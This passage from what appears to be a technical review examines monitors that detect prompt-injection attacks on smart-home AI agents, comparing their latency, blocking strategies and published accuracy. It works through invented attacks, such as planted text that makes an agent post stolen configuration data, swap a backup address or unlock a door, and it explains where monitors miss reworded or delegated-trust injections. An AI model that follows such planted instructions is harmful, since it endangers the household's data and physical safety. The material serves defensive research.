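For AegisMCP, waiting for the window takes much longer than any calculation. Suppose a window opens at time 0, closes at 10 seconds and waits 2 more seconds for late records. If a call happens *a* seconds after the window opens, the monitor starts processing it after a delay of

12 − a seconds

The delay ranges from 2 seconds for a call at the end of the window to 12 seconds for one at the start. It averages 7 seconds if calls arrive at random. Building the graph, scoring it and delivering the alert take additional time.

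In the running example, the agent posts the stolen summary at 02:14:12. If the window opened at 02:14:05, processing starts at 02:14:17, five seconds after the data left. If windows instead open at multiples of ten seconds, processing starts at 02:14:22, ten seconds after.

AegisMCP describes its end-to-end alerting as sub-second, but it also attributes most of the delay to the window and sets a target of 30 seconds at the 95th percentile. The sub-second claim can only refer to the time after the window closes. A faster model would barely reduce the delay, because the model takes less than a millisecond to run.

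Shorter windows would help more. A one-second window with a 0.2-second allowance would reduce the wait to between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds, but it would split almost every session. The monitor could instead keep running totals for each open session and calculate a new score after every event. The N150 has enough computing power for this, at 0.69 ms per score, but the monitor would have to correct a score if an earlier record arrived late.

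### What an alert can still limit

An agent can operate a device much faster than AegisMCP can raise an alert. In the deployment study, Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands from the agent's message to the hub's confirmation that the device had changed state. The average was 117 ms, and 95% took no more than 152 ms:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Agent's message reaches the broker | 36.4 ms |
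| Home Assistant reads the device's current state | 28.6 ms |
| Home Assistant operates the device | 27.6 ms |
| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 ms |

The team concludes that a monitor could intercept an action on a door lock, because a lock takes about 500 ms to move. Confirmation arrives about 52 ms after Home Assistant starts to operate the device, and a stop command would take about 64 ms to send and carry out, which leaves roughly 380 ms for the decision. AegisMCP's model could decide in that time if it scored each event immediately, but the language-model judges in Advani's test could not.

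Even this estimate is optimistic. The team timed a light rather than a lock, and stated the 500 ms without measuring it. The lock would also have to accept a new command while its bolt was moving. Otherwise, the monitor could only relock the door afterwards, which wouldn't help if someone waiting outside had already opened it. The paper also gives 1 to 2 seconds for a motorised valve and less than 5 ms for a solid-state relay, an electronic switch with no moving parts.

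An alert is useful if the harm continues after the alert arrives and someone, or some program, has responded.

| Attack | What happens before an alert at 2 to 12 s | What a response can still limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts a small configuration file | All the data leave | Use of stolen passwords and tokens |
| Agent uploads a large video archive | A small part leaves | Most of the upload |
| Camera streams secretly | A few seconds of video leave | The rest of the stream |
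| Malicious server receives data repeatedly | The first transfer may finish | Later transfers |
| Agent unlocks a door | The door is unlocked | How long it stays unlocked |
| Agent silences an alarm before a break-in | The alarm goes quiet | The break-in, if the alarm is back on in time |

How much data a monitor can save depends partly on the size of the theft. On a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, a one-gigabyte video archive takes about 800 seconds to send, so a monitor that cut the connection after 12 seconds would stop more than 98% of it from leaving. The 1,204 bytes in the running example would be sent almost at once, before that monitor acted.

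These figures assume an automatic response. A sleeping owner may not read the alert for hours, and by then the archive has gone too. A monitor needs to check a call before it runs if the call could quickly do irreversible harm. In a home, this applies mainly to unlocking doors, sending private data to unfamiliar addresses and switching dangerous equipment on or off.

### Checking a call before it runs

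AegisMCP's proxy already relays every MCP message, so it could hold a call until the monitor had scored it. As published, it only records the call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a separate project with a similar name that does check calls in advance. It works as a firewall between the model's decision and the tool:

1. Added code in the agent's software intercepts the tool call and pauses the agent.
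2. A gateway extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text inside nested structures.
3. It compares that text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a query or paths to password files.
4. It applies the owner's policies and then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to approve.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the check added a median delay of 8.3 ms. The delay was no more than 14.7 ms for 95% of calls and 23.1 ms for 99%. The paper's chart of the same measurements shows slightly different values, but both sets are far shorter than the 1 to 30 seconds the paper gives for a typical model response. The paper doesn't specify the hardware, so the check might be slower on a small hub.

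Checking a command before it runs also relaxes the time limit. If a monitor checks an unlock command only after it has run, it has to decide before the bolt finishes moving. If the monitor holds the command instead, the door stays locked until it decides. A judge that takes 600 ms is too slow to check the command afterward but acceptable for checking it first, because the owner only waits a little longer at the door. The same delay would be annoying for a light switch.

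The accuracy results are less informative than the timings. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues chose those attacks from the categories that its patterns cover. Eleven were database injections and only two were data exfiltration. The firewall wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4% to 2.6%). All six were database queries containing "or". A home agent would seldom make such queries, so its false-alarm rate could be quite different.

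A per-call false-alarm rate also understates how often sessions are interrupted. If 1.2% of calls cause a false alarm independently, about 4.7% of four-call sessions will contain at least one. A home with 50 such sessions a day would get two or three interruptions daily.

The firewall examines calls one at a time, so it has the same weakness as a permission check. Its only exfiltration pattern combines data size with an external web address, and the owner's backup to a cloud server could match it as easily as the theft. AegisMCP's session features could supply the history of earlier calls, but a check that runs before a call can't use the size or status of that call's result.

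The firewall modifies the agent's software, which a household can't do with a cloud agent, so it would have to hold calls at the hub's MCP proxy instead. If the proxy crashes, either every call stops or calls run unchecked, and the owner has to choose which in advance.

### Choosing between alerting, holding and blocking

| Response | Delay for an unflagged call | Result of a false alarm | When it prevents harm |
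|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | None | An unnecessary notification | When the harm continues until someone responds |
| Hold for approval | About 8 ms in the firewall's test | The task waits for a person | When the person makes the right decision |
| Block | About 8 ms in the firewall's test | The task fails | Even when nobody is at home |

When the firewall holds a call, the agent stops all other work and checks for an answer every 2 seconds, giving up after 5 minutes. The agent can therefore take up to 2 seconds to resume after a person responds, which is acceptable for installing a server but slow for a routine request.

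Whether to interrupt a call depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. If *P* is that probability, *H* is the harm that an interruption would prevent and *C* is the cost of interrupting a harmless task, an interruption is worthwhile when

P × H > (1 − P) × C

If there are about 36 false alarms for each real one, as estimated earlier, an interruption is justified only when the harm it would prevent is at least 36 times as bad as the interruption itself. Sending the home's access tokens to a stranger could easily meet that condition if the owner only has to tap a button. A light turning on at an odd hour would not, so an alert is enough.

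Blocking is more disruptive than holding because a harmless task fails, so it needs stronger evidence or a clear rule. A rule that forbids the agent to install servers is easy to justify in a home that seldom adds any. But blocking every connection to a new address would also stop the owner's first backup.

Approval works best when the owner has just made the request, because they are available to confirm it. If planted text triggers a tool call to unlock the door at 3 a.m., nobody may answer, and the safe result is for the call to fail when the approval request times out.

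Delaying some calls is more dangerous than running them. AegisMCP's testbed includes a scenario for responding to a water leak in the home. If the agent's call to close the valve were held for five minutes, the room could flood. Calls that make the home safer, such as closing a water valve, locking a door or turning on a siren, should therefore run immediately and produce only an alert. The opposite calls, such as unlocking a door, can wait for approval.

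Zhan and colleagues also suggest running fast checks on the hub and slower checks in the cloud for high-stakes actions. For an irreversible action, the cloud check would have to finish before the tool call runs. The hub would also need a rule for when the internet connection is down, and each cloud check could send private text outside the home.

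## Detecting calls caused by prompt injection

In a successful prompt injection, the agent reads the planted text, adopts its instructions and makes a harmful call. The usual terms are "exposure" for reading the text and "compliance" for following it.

Agents exposed to an injected instruction often do not act on it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on tasks from AgentDojo, which plants instructions in simulated emails, files and web pages. The agent made an unsafe call in 141 of 240 attacked cases and behaved safely in the other 99. A perfect exposure detector would flag all 240. The alerts in the 99 safe cases have some value, since an owner may want to know that an email contains an attack, but they are a poor reason to block the agent's next call.

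AegisMCP reads no text by default, so it can detect only the calls that follow an injection. Its scripted tests don't separate the three events either, because the paper describes no sessions in which an agent reads planted text and ignores it.

### Injected calls that resemble ordinary ones

An injection's effect on a session can be easy or hard to see in the session's calls. In these invented examples, the agent reads the planted text in a web page or a message.

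| Effect of the injection | Owner's request | Calls | Difference from a legitimate session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a step | "Why does the camera keep dropping offline?" | `read_config → fetch_page → http_post` | The last call |
| Changes one argument | "Back up the configuration to my storage box, in the format its maker recommends" | `get_address → fetch_page → read_config → http_post` | The address in the last call |
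| Matches a legitimate request | "Read me my messages" | `read_messages → unlock` | None |

During the backup, the agent looks up the storage box's address and then reads the maker's page, where an attacker has planted a different address. The agent calls the same tools in the same order as it would without the attack. AegisMCP might still detect the new address, but Zavrak's text classifier had its lowest recall on changed arguments.

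In the last example, a message contains an instruction to unlock the front door for a courier. On another day, the owner might say, "Read my messages and let the courier in if one has arrived." The agent would then make the same two calls with the same arguments. No analysis of the calls alone can tell these sessions apart. The monitor also needs the owner's request, which a hub doesn't normally receive when the agent runs in the cloud.

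### AegisMCP's text filter

AegisMCP can add some evidence from text by combining its behaviour score with a guardrail score:

fused score = 0.8 × behaviour + 0.2 × guardrail

AegisMCP's guardrail is an optional prompt filter with 20 example injections and 20 examples of harmless requests. One injection combines silencing a siren with unlocking a door, and the harmless requests include "backup zigbee network map" (Zigbee is a wireless standard for home devices).

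The table applies the formula to the invented behaviour scores from the earlier example, with invented guardrail scores.

| Session | Behaviour | Guardrail | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft to a new address, bluntly worded injection | 0.735 | 0.9 | 0.768 |
| Same theft, reworded injection | 0.735 | 0.1 | 0.608 |
| Owner's first backup to a new server | 0.735 | 0.1 | 0.608 |
| Theft to a familiar shared drive, bluntly worded injection | 0.415 | 0.9 | 0.512 |

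With the earlier thresholds of 0.5 for "observe" and 0.7 for "high", fusion separates the bluntly worded theft from the backup. It also moves the theft to the shared drive up to "observe". But the reworded theft gets the same score as the backup again, and its alert drops from "high" to "observe". The guardrail can contribute at most 0.2, so it can't raise an alert by itself at these thresholds.

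Zhan and colleagues say that fusion improves recall on explicitly worded attacks and remains robust when the wording changes, but they give no figures for either claim. The fused version appears as a bar in a chart but has no row in the main results table, so the headline recall of 55.7% does not measure the guardrail's effect.

The phrase list may also fit the test attacks too well. One of its injection phrases names MasterMCP, the framework the team used to create those attacks, and others name the testbed's camera and configuration file. A guardrail could recognise these names and still be poor at detecting injections in another home. The guardrail also needs access to the prompt. If the hub receives only tool calls from a cloud agent, the planted text may never pass through the guardrail.

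### Comparing the calls with the owner's request

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe AuthGraph, which compares what the agent did with what the owner's request allows. It uses separate language-model calls to produce two graphs:

1. A planner receives only the owner's request and the list of tools. It produces an authorisation graph, which lists the expected calls and the permitted sources of their sensitive arguments.
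2. A graph builder reads the agent's whole run, including any planted text, and records how information led to each call.
3. A checker goes through the two graphs together and looks for differences.

The planted text can't influence the initial plan because the planner never receives it. It can mislead the graph builder, but the checker uses only the builder's record of the calls and their arguments, not its explanation of why the agent made each call. To trace an argument, the checker searches the tools' original output.

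For the storage-box backup, the plan might require the address in `http_post` to come from `get_address`. The attacker's address came from `fetch_page`, so a search of the output from `get_address` would not find it.

The checker applies three tests:

- If the agent has finished every planned step, it blocks any further call to a tool outside the plan.
- If an unexpected call comes earlier, a language model decides whether it is a reasonable extra step, a sign that the agent skipped a step, or suspicious.
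- If the tool is acceptable, it checks whether each sensitive argument came from a permitted source.

Some requests depend on what the agent finds. If the owner asks it to let a courier in only if one has arrived, the planner can mark the message-reading step for replanning and list `unlock` as a permitted tool. The planner then reads the message and plans the remaining calls. This weakens the isolation, because an attacker could have written the message. Ordinary code still stops the planner from adding tools that aren't on the list.

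On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76% of tasks with AuthGraph and 79% without it. CaMeL, a stricter defence that fixes the permitted flow of data in advance, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 53% of tasks with it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%.

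With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success on AgentDyn fell from 52% to 2%, but task completion also fell, from 50% to 37%. So the small loss in task completion with GPT-4o doesn't hold for every model.

Each of the three tests reduced attack success on AgentDojo. The success rate rose to 12% without the automatic block, 21% without the judgement of unexpected tools and 18% without the argument check.

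The published argument check doesn't quite match the paper's explanation. If the search finds no match, the checker asks a language model to decide, with instructions to accept the argument unless it can quote an injected sentence from the permitted source. In the storage-box example, the injected sentence is on the maker's page, which isn't the permitted source for the address, so a model that followed these instructions would accept the attacker's address. The ablation suggests that the check works better than this in practice, but anyone rebuilding it should test this case.

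### When the owner delegates the decision

A detector that knows the owner's request can still miss an injection. Suppose the owner says, "Send the configuration to the address in Sam's email," and an attacker has changed that address. The agent uses the right tools and takes the address from the place the owner named, so AuthGraph can't distinguish the attacked session from a legitimate one.

Wang and colleagues exclude such cases from their evaluation, arguing that the owner chose to trust the email. This definition of authorisation is defensible, but the household still loses its data. About 40% of AgentDyn tasks delegate trust in this way. The team found only two missed attacks of this kind among 60 samples, mostly because the agents refused the injected instructions or gave other signs of an attack. Including those two would presumably raise the reported 2% attack success rate.

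A record outside the conversation can settle some of these cases. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that manage computer networks. Before a high-impact change, a gate checks a trusted record for the approval, the maintenance period and the approved tool, device and change, and doesn't accept claims of approval made in messages.

Agents using three local models of seven or eight billion parameters chose unsafe tools in 82.5% of 240 attacked runs without a defence. Asking a model to judge the proposed call without showing it the untrusted text reduced this to 10%. The gate allowed no unsafe calls (95% upper limit on the rate, 1.58%) and allowed every approved change. A fixed rule that always blocked the configuration tool still left unsafe calls in 5% of attacked runs and blocked every approved change.

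The result is perfect largely because the attacker is assumed to be unable to alter the approval record, and the benchmark defines safety by that record. Each test also covers only one tool choice. Still, the gate needs little computing power and would suit a hub. A household could keep a list of approved backup servers or expected visitors where the agent can't edit it. The owner would have to keep the list current, which is easier for backup servers than for couriers.

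### Tracing each argument to its source

*Agent-Sentry* tries to avoid making a new plan for every request by learning where arguments come from in normal sessions. Each call includes a record of whether an argument came from the owner's request or an earlier tool, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The system treats emails and web pages as untrusted because other people can write them.

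One feature counts how many untrusted sources in a row led to an argument. For an argument with one source, the count *D* is

- 0 if the source is the owner's request or a trusted tool
- 1 plus the largest *D* among the source call's own arguments if the source is untrusted

If an argument has several sources, the system uses the largest count. The following table applies this rule to the address in `http_post`. In each case, the owner's request names the email the agent should read.

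| Route of the address | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request → `http_post` | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's request → email → `http_post` | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Owner's request → email → linked web page → `http_post` | 1 + (1 + 0) | 2 |

According to the paper, a count of two or more is a sign that an injection has passed through several sources. A harmless session can have the same count, for instance if Sam's email links to a page that contains the server's address. The count is therefore only one of 17 features in an XGBoost classifier. The other features include the number of earlier calls and the share of arguments that appear word for word in the request.

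The classifier estimates the probability that a call is malicious. *Agent-Sentry* allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For calls in between, it checks the argument values against an allow-list of values from earlier benign sessions. If a value is missing from the list and its source isn't trustworthy, a language model compares the call with the owner's request.

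The list alone wouldn't be enough, because the same address can be legitimate in one task and an attacker's choice in another. In one of the benchmark's office tasks, a colleague is a legitimate recipient, while in another an attacker wants the agent to email the same person. A monitor that checks only the address has to allow both emails or block both. *Agent-Sentry* can use the address's source, which is the request in the first session and an untrusted tool in the second.

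The system allowed 96.4% of 3,299 benign sessions and blocked 96.8% of 2,081 successful injections, all recorded in advance. It needed the language model for only 3.1% of its decisions about actions. Its 3.2% miss rate isn't comparable with AuthGraph's 1% attack success rate, because the recordings contain only attacks that had already succeeded, while AuthGraph's rate is also lowered by injections that the agent ignores.

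The classifier performed worse on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. Trained only on the team's own benchmark, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed just 64.4% of benign sessions. Many of the original tasks ask the agent to get details from a file, such as reading a bill and paying it, so legitimate call arguments come from untrusted text. A household that often makes such requests would probably get many false alarms.

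The paper's abstract reports allowing 95.1% of benign sessions and blocking 94.3% of attacks. These figures come from a rule-based version that the team fitted and tested on the same sessions. On held-out sessions, that version allowed 87.1% of benign sessions and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

The source labels are also a weak point because they come from the agent, which may already be following an injection. *Agent-Sentry* checks each label by searching for the value in its claimed source and in earlier untrusted text, but according to the paper, it still depends on the agent's own reports.

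### Re-running the agent without the planted text

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe a different system with nearly the same name. AgentSentry, without the hyphen, tests whether untrusted text caused the agent's next action. After each tool result, it takes these steps:

1. It saves the agent's state before the next action runs.
2. It re-runs the model in four set-ups that vary the user's input and the tool's output. None of these runs can affect the outside world.
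3. It checks whether the proposed action persists after a filter removes instructions from the tool's output but keeps useful facts.
4. If the action depends on the removed text, it cleans the saved state, revises the action and lets the agent continue.

In the courier example, the owner only asked to hear the messages. Once the instruction to unlock the door is removed from the message, the agent should no longer propose `unlock`, which suggests that the message caused the call. If the owner had asked the agent to let in any courier who had arrived, the agent should propose the call again because the message still reports the arrival. The test takes the owner's request into account without needing a complete plan in advance.

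Detection also depends on how well the filter separates instructions from facts. A false address in Sam's email may look like a fact. If the filter keeps it, the agent will probably propose the same transfer in both runs.

On AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks across three black-box models and three families of attack. The agents completed an average of 76.1% of the owner's tasks while under attack. The false positive rate on benign tasks ranged from 2.06% to 5.15%, which corresponds to two to five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rates could be quite different.

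### Whether an edge device could run these systems

| | AuthGraph | *Agent-Sentry*, XGBoost | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | AgentDojo, live runs | Its own benchmark, recorded runs | AgentDojo, live runs |
| Agent's model | GPT-4o | Several, including Qwen 3.5-35B | Three black-box models |
| Attacks | Success fell from 40% to 1% | 3.2% of successful attacks missed | No successes observed |
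| Benign tasks | 76% completed, down from 79% | 96.4% of sessions allowed | 2.06% to 5.15% false positives |
| Extra model use | Planner, graph builder and checker | Judge for 3.1% of actions | Four re-runs after each tool result |

AuthGraph increased the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used 4.2 times as many tokens. Its helper models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a hub would have to send the owner's request and the tools' output to a cloud service. The hub could do the text searches and automatic blocking itself, but it could not do the planning as accurately.

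*Agent-Sentry* is the most plausible of the three for a small device. Its classifier has only 100 shallow decision trees, and the classifier and allow-list together took less than 10 ms per session. But its judge, which took 1.2 seconds per call on two graphics processors with 96 GB of memory each, is much too large for a hub. A smaller judge would be less accurate. A seven-billion-parameter model, used alone with a simple prompt, allowed only 70.5% of benign sessions.

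A hub could instead ask the owner about uncertain calls. With 50 sessions a day and two actions in each, a 3.1% rate would mean about three questions a day. The system also wrongly blocked 3.6% of benign sessions, which would add nearly two interruptions a day. A hub could add fields for argument sources to the tools it offers over MCP, but it couldn't change a cloud agent's system prompt, which *Agent-Sentry* also modifies. The hub would still need the owner's request to calculate several features.

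AgentSentry is designed for a local program that uses a remote model, so the hub wouldn't have to run the model. But if each set-up takes one model run, a session with four tool results needs 16 extra runs. This could be acceptable before unlocking a door, but less so every time someone switches on a light. The hub must also be able to save and restore the agent's state, which is possible in principle with a local framework such as OpenClaw, which the team used in a case study, but not when Claude controls the house from the cloud.

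### Separating exposure from compliance inside the model

Other monitors use activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It adds little computation because the model has already calculated them, but, like MindGuard, it needs internal data that cloud providers don't normally share.

Sinha tested whether such probes detect that an agent has been exposed to planted text or predict that it will comply with it. Researchers often train a probe to separate unsafe runs from all other runs, which include both clean sessions and attacks that the agent ignored. The probe can do quite well by recognising planted text, even if it can't predict whether the agent will follow it.

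To separate the two abilities, Sinha compared

- the 99 attacked-but-safe cases with 40 clean ones, to measure detection of exposure
- the 141 unsafe cases with the 99 attacked-but-safe ones, to measure prediction of compliance

Each run had three steps. To detect compliance, the monitors could use only the two steps before the action, so they couldn't rely on recognising the unsafe call itself. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

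| Training comparison | Monitor | AUROC for exposure | AUROC for the coming unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs against all others | Nearest-centroid probe | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| Unsafe against attacked-but-safe | Nearest-centroid probe | Not tested | 0.763 |
| Unsafe against attacked-but-safe | Logistic probe | Not tested | 0.853 |
| Unsafe against attacked-but-safe | Text classifier | Not tested | 0.855 |

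The nearest-centroid probe compares a case's activations with the average for each class. With the usual training, it detected exposure perfectly but was much worse at predicting the unsafe call. Changing the training comparison raised its score on that prediction from 0.672 to 0.763. The further rise to 0.853 came with a different classifier, so the new comparison accounts for only about half of the total gain.

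The text classifier, which uses words and word pairs from the text the agent received, predicted compliance on familiar tasks as well as the best probe did, so activations gave no clear advantage there. Activations did help detect exposure, where the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 and a trained text monitor had 0.908.

As another control, Sinha kept all cases from each user task in the same part of the data. The AUROC then fell to 0.795 for the logistic probe and 0.780 for the text classifier, so both had apparently learned something about particular tasks. The logistic probe also predicted compliance in two other models, with AUROCs of 0.896 for Mistral-7B and 0.912 for OLMo-2-7B.

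These results cover only attacks that make an agent choose an unsafe tool, not attacks that change an argument, such as the storage box's address. Once the agent had proposed an unsafe tool, a simple list of unsafe tools caught it, so the probe's main benefit was an earlier warning. In a home, such a list would be less useful for `unlock`, which can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request.

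### Probes that learn the position in a conversation

A probe may score highly at detecting exposure without recognising injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that AgentDojo's attacks tend to occur at predictable points and make tool results longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and not the words or the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

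The study collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models and added controls for these clues. One control is a clean twin, which is the same point in the same task without the injection. Another is a harmless look-alike, which has the attack's formatting but contains an ordinary notice. A third is a harmless instruction addressed to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

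The AUROC of the position-and-length classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The ordinary probes also did poorly on the controls. The next table gives the median share that each kind of probe flagged at its default threshold. "Matched" probes were trained with clean twins and look-alikes as extra negative examples, along with other clean moments and attacks in plain text.

| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched probe, new applications |
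|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the training data. When Kale and Vishwanath trained their own classifier on the standard data, it still flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications. Training with the matched examples reduced this to 17%.

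In new applications, the matched probe raised fewer false alarms but missed 42% of plain-text attacks. The same could happen in a new smart-home application, so a manufacturer would need to test the threshold on that application's normal traffic. Even in familiar applications, some of the probe's detections may depend on attacker account names that AgentDojo reuses.

The probes are more useful as a first filter than as a reason to block calls. In familiar applications, with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, the matched probe caught a median 95% of the attacks that fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. A home with 200 tool results a day would need about two extra checks a day for false alarms. But the probe detects exposure to an injection, and the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs with the formatted attack. So even without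 false alarms, the second check would have to separate injections the agent ignored from those it was about to follow.

The six models have between eight and 31 billion parameters. A household that already runs one of them could add a probe with little extra computation, but a household with a cloud agent could not. According to Kale and Vishwanath, the matched examples also improve a text-only filter, which would be easier to use on a hub that receives readable tool output.

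### Tests against attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a monitor can lower its detection rate. The AegisMCP paper reports tests only with scripted attacks, which don't respond to the detector, so AegisMCP's recall against attackers who adapt is unknown. Zhang and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their evaluation of AgentSentry, but AgentSentry is a general defence for agents rather than a monitor for small hardware.
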